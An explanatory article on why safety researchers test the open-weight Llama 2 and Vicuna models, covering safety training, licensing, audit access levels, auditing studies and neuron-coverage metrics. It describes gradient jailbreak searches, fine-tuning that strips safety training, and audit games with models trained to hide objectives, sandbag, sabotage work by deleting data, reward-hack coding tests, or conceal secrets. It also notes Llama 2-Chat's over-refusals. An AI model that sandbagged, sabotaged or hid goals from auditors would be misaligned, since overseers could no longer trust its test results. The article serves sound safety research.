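# Why safety researchers test Llama 2 and Vicuna, and what open weights let them measure

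## What are Llama 2 and Vicuna, and why did safety researchers adopt them?

Llama 2 is a family of large language models that Meta released in July 2023. Vicuna is a chatbot that a team from five universities made by further training Meta's models on conversations people had with ChatGPT. Almost anyone who accepts the licence can download either one and run it on their own hardware. Both are open-weight models, which means their makers publish the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine what text the model produces.

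Safety researchers have used Llama 2 and Vicuna as standard test subjects for years. In a typical experiment, a researcher gives a model a set of prompts, called the test suite, and counts the harmful replies. The researcher can't tell from the count alone whether the suite exercised much of the model or repeatedly tested the same small part. To find out, the researcher has to examine the model's internal activity. That requires white-box access, the ability to read and change what is inside the model, because black-box access provides only the replies.

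### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks.

Each block has two layers. The attention layer lets a token's vector take in information from the tokens before it, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward layer then transforms each vector separately. Both layers add their result to the vector they received. If h is the vector that enters a block, the block computes

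a = h + attention(norm(h))

and passes on

h′ = a + feedforward(norm(a)),

where norm rescales the numbers to a standard size. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each coordinate of a layer's output is a neuron, and the number it takes for a given input is its activation.

After the last block the model turns the final token's hidden state into a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

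p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u).

The software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for measuring how thorough a safety test is, describes this loop as repeating until the model produces an end-of-text marker. Every pass produces a new hidden state at each layer, so even a short reply involves a great many activations.

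A model with only this basic training will continue a harmful request as readily as it continues a recipe. Developers therefore add safety training, a later stage that teaches the model to refuse. It isn't always obvious what counts as a refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of refusals, counts a reply as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the unsafe request, even when it opens with an apology. It counts every other reply as a refusal, including one that says "Sure" but offers nothing useful.

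A jailbreak prompt is designed to make a safety-trained model produce what it was trained to refuse. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) treats jailbreaking as a search for a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where G is a harmful goal and LLM(P) is the model's reply. JUDGE, often a second language model, judges whether the reply serves the goal.

### Llama 2 and its safety training

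Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (another word for weights). It released all but the 34-billion version, which it held back because it had not had time for enough red teaming, the practice of having people try to provoke bad output before release. Each released size comes as a base model, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, and as Llama 2-Chat, which Meta trained further as an assistant.

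The safety training of the chat version went through several steps, which Touvron and colleagues describe at length. Annotators first wrote prompts that they thought would draw an unsafe reply, then wrote a safe reply themselves, and the model learned to imitate these examples. After a few thousand of them Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Here an annotator writes a risky prompt, compares two of the model's replies and picks the safer. A separate reward model learns to predict the choice by minimising

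−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where r is the score for a reply to prompt x, y_c is the reply the annotator chose, y_r is the one they rejected, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen reply's score pulls ahead. Further training then pushes the chat model towards replies that score well. Meta built one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, since the two goals can conflict, and collected over 1.4 million comparisons in all.

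The last technique was context distillation. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt, collected the reply, and trained the model to give that reply without the instruction. Meta kept only the replies that the safety reward model scored higher than the model's original replies, which it gave without the instruction.

More than 350 people took part in the red teaming. Over several rounds, the number of prompts that drew a reply violating the safety guidelines fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour on the 7-billion-parameter model. Part of the smaller chat models' behaviour comes from the largest one. In one training step, Meta generated many replies with the 70-billion-parameter model and kept the best, then fine-tuned the smaller models on those replies instead of repeating the step with each model.

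All this made Llama 2-Chat cautious, sometimes too cautious. It wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but did so much more often when harmless requests looked dangerous. One of Meta's examples is a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, a sweet.

### Why "open-weight" and not "open-source"

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* covers the trained weights and the code for running, training and fine-tuning the model, but not the training data. Touvron and colleagues describe that data only in outline, as a mix of publicly available sources that is nearly 90% English and includes nothing from Meta's products or services. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the original training or check whether a particular test prompt was in the training data.

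Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, nonetheless presented the release as open source, as Fortune (2023) reported. In a clause aimed at large rivals, the licence requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Users also may not use the model or its output to improve any other language model, except derivatives of Llama 2. A research group would therefore breach the licence if it used Llama 2's refusals to teach a competitor's model to refuse. An acceptable use policy also rules out whole fields, including weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure.

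The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected. Its definition forbids discrimination against persons or groups (point 5) and against fields of endeavour (point 6), and in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* it found that Meta's terms discriminate in both ways. It argued against limits on use on the grounds that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out well. A year later, in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it repeated the complaint and said the Llama 3 licences had added further restrictions.

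The dispute over the term "open-source" matters little to researchers who want to measure activations, because they can download the weights. But "open-weight" is more accurate, since "open-source" would suggest freedoms that the licence withholds and perhaps access to data that Meta never published.

### Vicuna

The first Vicuna came out on 30 March 2023, before Llama 2 existed. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that the group started from Meta's earlier LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The model learned to predict the chatbot's side of each conversation. Training took one day on eight graphics cards, or about 190 card-hours, compared with 135,000 for the original LLaMA model, and cost around $300.

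Vicuna's training did not include safety training like Meta's. LMSYS removed some inappropriate or low-quality conversations from the training data, but warned that the model had "not been sufficiently optimized to guarantee safety". In the public demonstration, LMSYS screened users' inputs with an OpenAI moderation tool, which is separate from the model, so researchers who download the weights get Vicuna without it. LMSYS also had no plan to release the training conversations, so Vicuna, like Llama 2, has open weights but not open training data.

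Vicuna 1.5, from the summer of 2023, matters most here because LMSYS switched its base model to Llama 2. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 125,000 ShareGPT conversations, again using only supervised imitation. The card lists research as the model's primary use, and Meta's licence still applies.

Vicuna does refuse some requests. It probably learned to do this from ChatGPT, since the shared conversations it was trained on presumably included some refusals.

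### Nearly the same model, with different safety training

Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5 share a base model. They have the same blocks, vocabulary and number of neurons, so a measurement that works on one works on the other without adaptation. Meta's later training included a large safety effort, while LMSYS added no safety training of its own. The two teams also used different data for ordinary conversation, so some of the difference in behaviour may come from that rather than from safety training.

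Xie and colleagues gave many models 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, worded as direct instructions with no disguise. Llama-2-7b-chat fulfilled 14% of them and Vicuna-7b-v1.5 fulfilled 35%. Vicuna ran with its usual system prompt, a standing instruction to give helpful and polite answers, while Llama 2 ran with none. When the team gave Llama 2 a helpful system prompt too, it fulfilled only 10%, so the difference in system prompts does not explain the gap.

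Neither percentage measures how often a model gives dangerous replies, because the topics range from sexual crimes to legal advice, and most models answer legal questions freely. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model judged the replies. Its agreement with human labels was 81% on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so it may have misjudged some replies, but an error as large as the gap is unlikely.

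Human judges have found the same ordering. In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had three annotators read six models' replies to 939 risky questions. The annotators found 3 harmful replies from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and 52 from Vicuna-7B (the older version 1.3). These rates are far lower than those Xie and colleagues found, partly because the annotators treated general advice with a suitable disclaimer as harmless. In Meta's own test, on roughly 2,000 prompts, Vicuna was also among the worst of the models compared, but Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their content standards probably favoured Llama 2-Chat.

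### Practical reasons for adoption

One reason safety researchers adopted these models is that the smaller versions fit on a single research graphics card. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision for running such models, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26. The cards Meta used to train Llama 2 hold 80 gigabytes. MBZUAI's *Collaboration releases Vicuna*, an announcement from one of the universities involved, advertised that the 13-billion model fits on a single modern card. The 70-billion Llama 2 needs about 140 gigabytes at the same precision, so it requires more than one card, which puts it out of reach for some university groups.

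The released weights also stay the same. Meta's model card describes Llama 2 as a "static model". Vicuna's public version history, LMSYS's *vicuna-7b-v1.5* (2023), lists every change with a date and an identifier, and the entries from August to November 2023 are edits to the description page and added evaluation results. A researcher can name the exact version behind a result, and a sceptic can download that version years later and rerun the test.

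Closed models, by contrast, can change between tests. Xie and colleagues ran their 440 requests on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The June 2023 version fulfilled 27% of them, the November 2023 version 11%, and the January 2024 version 16%. Anyone who ran a new safety test on the model in summer and again in winter, without specifying the same version, could have mistaken OpenAI's update for an effect of the test. Chao and colleagues say that much of the earlier work on jailbreak prompts is impossible to reproduce, partly because it relies on "evolving proprietary APIs", the online interfaces through which companies sell access to their models.

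Repeatable results require fixed settings as well as fixed weights. When Xie and colleagues ran Llama-2-7b-chat with an incorrect chat format, it fulfilled 44% of the requests, more than Vicuna did with the correct format. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. They found that one neglected setting, the number of tokens a model may generate before scoring, could change the measured success of an attack by up to 30%. Their benchmark fixes that number at 512 and always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt to the same weights should give the same reply. They ran it on 33 models and defences.

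Shared benchmarks gave researchers another reason to choose these two models. Chao and colleagues chose the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna v1.5 as test models, and wrote or gathered 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. They published the prompts and replies so that later teams could compare results. These two models differ in size as well as safety training, so a gap between them is harder to interpret than one between the 7-billion-parameter versions. Llama 2 is also the basis for tools that assess replies: the classifier that Mazeika and colleagues built is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, was built from the 7-billion-parameter version. Each result on the pair gives later teams more to compare with, which helps explain why researchers kept testing these 2023 models after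 newer ones had overtaken them.

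## What can a tester do with the weights that a chat interface does not allow?

A person who has downloaded Llama 2 can not only read its replies but also see how probable each token was, record the hidden states, calculate gradients and retrain the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts these kinds of access into levels and matches each level to the tests it makes possible. The paper is about audits, which are structured evaluations of an AI system's risks, often by outsiders. It places grey-box access, a partial view of the model's internals, between black-box and white-box access. It treats information about how the developer built the model as a separate category.

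### What each level of access adds

Testers need only text to find out whether a given prompt draws a harmful reply, and that was all Xie and colleagues needed to compare Llama 2 with Vicuna. Testers can also send the same question several times and compare the replies, because a model that makes up an answer may make up a different one each time. But they see only the replies the software picked, so a refusal looks the same whether the model was almost certain to refuse or came close to complying.

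Token probabilities show the difference. The probability of a whole reply A to a prompt Q is the product

p(A | Q) = p(a₁ | Q) × p(a₂ | Q, a₁) × … × p(aₙ | Q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

where a₁ to aₙ are the reply's tokens. With this a tester can ask how likely the model is to comply with a request that it has just refused. Suppose it would give a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 tries. With text alone, the tester would have to collect about 10,000 replies to expect to see it once. With probabilities, the tester can feed in that reply and calculate 0.0001 from a single pass through the model. The true risk is higher, since the model could put the same harmful content in many other words.

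With access to hidden states, a tester can check what information is present inside the model while it produces a reply. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state h and calculates a score w · h + b, with w and b learned from labelled examples. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers differently after a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With only text, the auditor can look for slanted answers in a collection of conversations, but finding none doesn't rule them out elsewhere. If no probe can distinguish the two kinds of user using the hidden states, that is stronger evidence against slanted answers, because the model can't adjust its answers to something it doesn't represent. However, a simple classifier can miss information that the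 model encodes in a complicated way, and Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect. Testers also use hidden states to measure test coverage, which is how much of the model a test suite has activated.

A gradient measures how much a chosen quantity, such as the probability that the model starts to comply with a harmful request, would change if each number in the calculation changed slightly. The safety question is how badly the model would behave if an attacker found the most damaging prompt. With an image model, the tester can use the gradient directly to adjust the pixels. Text is harder because there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so testers use gradients to choose which changes to try. Casper and colleagues point out that these searches often produce strings that look like nonsense, which a person writing prompts by hand would almost never find. They add that several of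 the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from running a gradient search on an open-weight model and reusing the result.

A tester with gradients can also attack the hidden states, adding a small vector δ to h and searching for the δ most likely to make the model comply with a harmful request. This is easier than searching for a prompt, because hidden states, unlike tokens, can change by any amount. It is reassuring if the model still refuses, but the tester learns less if it complies, because there may be no prompt that would produce the altered hidden state.

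Access to the weights also lets a tester change the model. To find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only stopped the model from showing it, the tester can fine-tune the model on a few examples of the unwanted behaviour and check whether the ability returns. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same, so the test matches a real threat. If the ability does not return, the result is weaker evidence than if it does, because fine-tuning depends on settings that developers may spend weeks or months choosing, and an outsider may have chosen badly.

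A tester with the weights still doesn't know what the model learned from. With the training data and documentation, the tester could check whether the model saw the test prompts during training, in which case a good score means little. Casper and colleagues also mention audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and child-abuse-related material earlier users had overlooked. Auditors can also use documentation to spot a bad decision before anyone sees its effects. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives an example from Facebook, whose news feed once weighted an emoji reaction five times as heavily as a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, about two years after the change, and the public learned of it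 from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking formula could have questioned it much earlier.

### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, even with limited documentation, is too little for a rigorous audit. As far as the public knew when they wrote, outside auditors of the leading closed models had worked with that at most. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger, such as jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour). A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

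Black-box auditors can't examine the parts of a system separately. LMSYS's public demonstration of Vicuna, for instance, included a moderation tool, and a tester could have mistaken its effects for the model's own behavior. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give for their answers tend not to match how they reached them. When a black-box test finds a fault, about the only remedy available is to train the model on the bad examples, which may not remove the cause.

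Casper and colleagues also say that white-box audits find more problems even in a system that the public will only use through a chat window. They warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public and regulators unwarranted confidence in the system.

Cen and Alur ask how much access an auditor should have at minimum. An auditor who has only the training data, only the training procedure, or only the architecture without the weights can't determine how a particular model behaves, because the same data, procedure or architecture can produce many models that behave differently. The auditor therefore needs at least black-box access to the trained model.

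They also see practical advantages in black-box testing. The tests reveal little of a company's technology, and auditors can run them before release, on situations that have not yet come up. Because the tests work on any architecture, auditors can apply one standard test to many systems and keep using it after a developer redesigns the model. A probe is harder to reuse because it fits the hidden states of the model it was trained on. Black-box tests also measure what the system does when someone uses it. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

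The two papers disagree only in part. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not sufficient in every context, since it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. They also accept Casper and colleagues' point that looking inside a model may be more informative about how to correct a fault. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box attacks are useful, and that some of the most effective attacks on language models involve people writing prompts.

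Casper and colleagues want high levels of access whenever an audit calls for high scrutiny, while Cen and Alur want black-box access guaranteed and any further access justified by the question the auditor has to answer. Cen and Alur think full access to everything behind a model is often unnecessary, because auditors can't tailor a standard procedure to every system. They also think very broad access could help attackers or make a company lose its competitive advantage.

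Their own mathematics helps to show when the extra access matters. They write a requirement on a model f as g(f) ≤ 0. A New York City law on hiring software, for example, concerns the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. An auditor can estimate a rate by sampling, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access there. But they also give the example of a limit on worst-case harm,

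g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η, taken over all prompts x in a set S,

where ℓ measures the harm in the reply and η is the most that the rule allows. Sampling is a poor way to check this. If a fraction q of the prompts in S draws harmful replies, then n random prompts all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the auditor can be about 95% confident that q is below 0.1%. That says almost nothing about the worst prompt in S, which is the one a jailbreaker is looking for. A gradient search at least goes after it directly, though a search that comes back empty doesn't prove that no such prompt exists.

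Cen and Alur also assume that a model behaves the same way under test as in use, which safety researchers have reason to doubt. They write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but that holds only if the assumption is true. Elsewhere they list the assumption as an open problem, along with preventing developers from gaming an audit.

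### Do testers with more access find more?

One way to find out is a blind auditing game, in which one group of researchers trains a flaw into a model and a second group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four human teams audit a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited biases in reward models, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams did not all have the same access, but with one failure among four, nobody can separate the effect of access from the teams' skill. The same people also can't play again once they know the answer.

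AI agents can replay the game as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave an agent a chat interface, a search tool for the training data and tools for reading the model's internals. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents running in parallel raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that the tools for reading internals and the training-data search were key to winning. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a public copy of the model and report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) that it withstands black-box red-teaming, which suggests that the original also resists ordinary testing.

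This supports Casper and colleagues, with two reservations. Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, and one of the two winning tools needs the training data, which doesn't come with Llama 2.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game with a less encouraging result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran it with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means that a model hides abilities when someone tests it, which makes black-box results unfaithful. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not, and could give any of them harmless quirks as a distraction. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models.

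In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes meant to detect deception. It classified only one of five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. Black-box evidence misled the team most, because the quirks made honest models look suspicious. The probes did better and correctly flagged a sandbagger, but the quirks caused false alarms there too, and the team couldn't tell which signals to trust.

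In the second phase the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correctly answered test question brought out the full ability of every sandbagger. It also improved some of the honest models, so a jump in score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team ended with two correct out of five, which is still worse than guessing. The small improvement may not be due to access alone, because the team had also had more time.

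Auditors can find a model's flaw without examining its internals when nobody has trained the model to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A researcher then had two hours to study the results and identified all five models correctly. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because a few damning transcripts were overlooked among thousands. The researcher identified the other two by reading the right transcripts.

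### When looking inside did not help

These games each involve a handful of models. AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, has 56 models, all built from Llama 3.3 70B. The team planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was correct.

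With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools don't read or change the tested model's activations, and each uses a second language model to generate many varied inputs. One has the tested model continue raw text without the usual chat format (58.0% success), another has it write the user's side of the conversation (53.2%), and the third supplies the first words of a reply for it to continue (51.6%). Tools that read or changed activations did worse than all three. They raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One of them, which pushes the hidden states in a direction associated with honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed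 the false leads.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call the three winning tools black-box because they use only the model's input and output tokens. But an ordinary chat window doesn't allow any of them, because it wraps every prompt in the chat format and doesn't let the user write the start of the model's reply. Someone with the weights controls all the text the model receives. So although these results count against reading activations, at least with present tools, they still give a tester a reason to want the weights.

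The agent was part of the problem. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that passed specific tests without solving the task. A tool that breaks activations into interpretable features found features related to competitive programming. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence.

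In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, while claiming not to know the user's gender. A second followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal, and a third gave hints about a secret word. A smaller language model, acting as auditor, tried to guess the secret.

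White-box tools clearly helped during ordinary conversations. One was the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from a middle layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer, and can reveal words the model doesn't go on to write. When the researchers asked about the secret directly, however, two simple text tricks improved the guesses more than the white-box tools did. Starting the model's reply for it, or having it write the user's next message, revealed the secret more than 90% of the time for the first two kinds of model. The secret word was hard to extract by any method.

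Cywiński and colleagues explain that the internals were less useful here because a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret, in which case the hidden states don't contain it. A tester with white-box access still has to find good prompts, because hidden states reflect only the processing that a prompt triggers.

They also found that the first version of their experiment had overstated how well the white-box tools work. In that version, they trained two kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations, which left traces of the secret throughout the activations. Other experiments with planted flaws could have the same weakness, and may make white-box methods look more effective than they would be on flaws that arise by accident.

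### Detecting false statements

Unlike planted flaws, false statements occur in every model, and researchers have proposed detectors for them that need different levels of access. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of these detectors on 17 datasets, covering question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and other tasks. Every detector judged the same replies. Some used only text, for instance by checking whether five further replies to the same question supported or contradicted the first. Others used token probabilities. The white-box detectors used hidden states or other internal signals, mostly by training a classifier on them.

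Each detector scores every reply, and the benchmark measures the percentage of the time that a false reply scores higher than a correct one. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect detector would give 100%. The table shows the average for each group of detectors, with all 17 datasets counting equally.

| Model | Text only | Token probabilities | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.6 | 67.8 | 69.1 |
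| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.1 | 66.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 64.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.8 | 65.2 | 65.8 |

On average, white-box detectors were barely better than those that used probabilities, and on one model they came last. But individual white-box detectors varied widely. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best, MIND, scored 75.5 and the worst, CCS, scored 56.7, while the best text-only detector scored 69.3. Hidden states gave the largest advantage when the models had to call software tools. On that task, a classifier called SAPLMA scored 93.2 on Llama-3.1-8B, about ten points more than any detector without access to the model's internals. Unlike simpler methods, SAPLMA has to be trained on replies labeled as true or false, so some of its lead may come from the labels. They can't explain all of it, because MIND trains without labels and scored 92.2 on the same task.

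In other cases the tester would have done better to ask the model. On mathematics problems, one detector asks Qwen3-8B whether its own answer is true or false and uses the probability it gives to "False". This detector scored 77.3, and the best of the eight white-box detectors scored 75.5. The method needs token probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show. A detector that used the model's stated confidence instead scored 53.9 on the same problems, close to guessing. But text alone sometimes worked better than white-box methods. For summaries by Llama-3.2-3B, checking further replies for contradictions scored 70.0, and no white-box detector scored above 62.4.

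Gaps of a point or two may be chance, because Li and colleagues used one fixed random seed and labels from a language model. The benchmark also covers only false statements, so it doesn't show how well any of these detectors would recognise a harmful reply. Internal access can also save computation, because many white-box detectors read the hidden states of a reply the model has already produced, whereas comparing several replies means generating all of them.

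## How is coverage calculated, and why does it need the model's internals?

Coverage is an idea from ordinary software testing. Programmers record which parts of a program run during a set of tests, so they can see which parts never ran. Statement coverage is the share of instructions that ran at least once. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes of the program's "if" statements that occurred in at least one test. Some industries set a minimum. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a space-engineering standard that requires 100% statement coverage for software at two of its critical levels.

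High coverage doesn't prove that a program works, because a faulty line can run without causing an error. Low coverage is more informative, since code that never ran hasn't been tested. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails only when its input is one particular number. Random tests would almost certainly miss that number, but a coverage report would show that one branch had never run.

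Code coverage doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, as Odena and Goodfellow explain in *TensorFuzz* (2018). The code that runs a network is mostly a fixed series of matrix multiplications, and the branches it takes depend on the size of the matrices and hardly at all on the numbers in them. A request for a recipe and a request for bomb-making instructions therefore run nearly the same lines of code. Pei and colleagues measured code coverage on 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code in every network.

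### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues replaced lines of code with neurons. Their criterion, neuron coverage (NC), is the share of neurons that at least one input pushes above a threshold t:

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where T is the test suite, N is the set of neurons, and out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n for input x. The formula printed in the paper has "for all x", which would count only the neurons that every input activates, but the explanation beside it requires just one input, and later studies do the same. With t at 0.75, the ten inputs that had run all of the code activated less than 34% of the neurons in every network. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers in this field and found none older than *DeepXplore*.

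Suppose a layer has four neurons and the threshold is 0.25. Prompt A produces the activations (0.6, 0.1, 0.0, 0.2), so it covers only the first neuron and NC is 1/4. Prompt B, a paraphrase of A, produces (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and covers the same neuron, so NC stays at 1/4. Prompt C, on a different topic, produces (0.1, 0.0, 0.7, 0.4) and covers the third and fourth neurons, which raises NC to 3/4. A tester could now look for a prompt that covers the second neuron, the only one still uncovered.

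NC is useful only if different kinds of input activate different neurons. Pei and colleagues checked this on a network of 268 neurons that reads handwritten digits, where an average image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, compared with about 46 for two images of different digits. So at least in this small network, a varied test suite would raise NC faster than a repetitive one.

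But NC can miss untested combinations. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron that detects noses and another that detects red. Few test pictures show a red nose, so a tester might never learn that the network mistakes a clown for a car. NC wouldn't reveal this gap, because an ordinary face covers the nose neuron and a red car covers the red one, even if no picture activates both together.

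*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) points out that a neuron below the threshold can still affect the network's answer. In many older networks, activations can't fall below zero, and an activation of zero has no influence on the next layer. In Llama 2, a layer's output can be negative. An activation of −5 moves the hidden state as far as one of 5, but NC counts only the positive one.

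### Ranges, rankings and distances

Most later criteria keep the same plan. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes it as dividing the network into units, applying a rule to the activations that the suite causes in each unit, and adding up the results. For NC, the unit is one neuron and the rule gives 1 or 0.

Ma and colleagues wanted to separate a neuron's ordinary behaviour from its extremes. They run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, low_n and high_n. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides this range into k equal sections and measures how many of them the test suite reaches:

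KMNC(T) = Σ_n (number of sections of n that T reaches) / (k × |N|).

Two other criteria look at activations outside the range. If U is the number of neurons that some input pushes above high_n, and L is the number that some input pushes below low_n, then neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) are

NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 × |N|) and SNAC(T) = U / |N|.

A test suite can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For a small digit-reading network, Ma and colleagues found that the standard 10,000 test images reached 70.4% of the sections (KMNC) when k was 1,000, but NBC was only 9.1%. The scores also depend heavily on the settings. KMNC fell to 39.7% when k was 10,000, and NBC fell to 0.7% when the researchers widened each neuron's range by half a standard deviation at both ends.

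Ma and colleagues also proposed two criteria that need no training data, because they rank the neurons in a layer against each other. Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that are ever among the k most active in their layer. Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) counts the different combinations of top neurons across all l layers:

TKNC(T) = |all neurons in top_k(x, i), for any x in T and any layer i| / |N|,

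TKNP(T) = number of different lists (top_k(x, 1), …, top_k(x, l)) for x in T.

TKNP can count a combination of neurons as new even when every neuron in it has appeared in earlier combinations. But in a large network, almost every input produces a new combination. When Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through a 25-layer image classifier, they counted 4,999 different combinations, even with k set to 1.

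Odena and Goodfellow measure distance instead. They store the activations for each input as a vector v(x) and treat a new input as new coverage if its nearest stored neighbour s is farther away than a chosen distance L:

‖v(x) − s‖ > L for the nearest stored s.

TensorFuzz introduced this rule for a fuzzer, a program that makes random changes to inputs and keeps those that put the tested system in a new state. Later papers call the resulting number of clusters TensorFuzz coverage (TFC).

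Yuan and colleagues objected that all these criteria chop continuous activations or distances into pieces, and that most of them treat neurons as if they worked independently. Their alternative, neural coverage (NLC), measures how much the activations in a layer vary and how much they vary together. The covariance of neurons i and j is the average, over the test suite, of

(o_i − mean of o_i) × (o_j − mean of o_j),

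where o_i is the activation of neuron i. When i and j are the same neuron, this is its variance. For a layer with m neurons,

NLC_layer(T) = (1/m²) × Σ_i Σ_j |cov(i, j)|,

and the score for the whole network is the sum over its layers. There is no threshold to choose.

A drawback of using variance is that an extra test can lower the score. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one neuron and two tests, which produce activations of 10 and −10. The variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes the original tests. Thresholds avoid this problem because a neuron that one test has covered stays covered when more tests are added.

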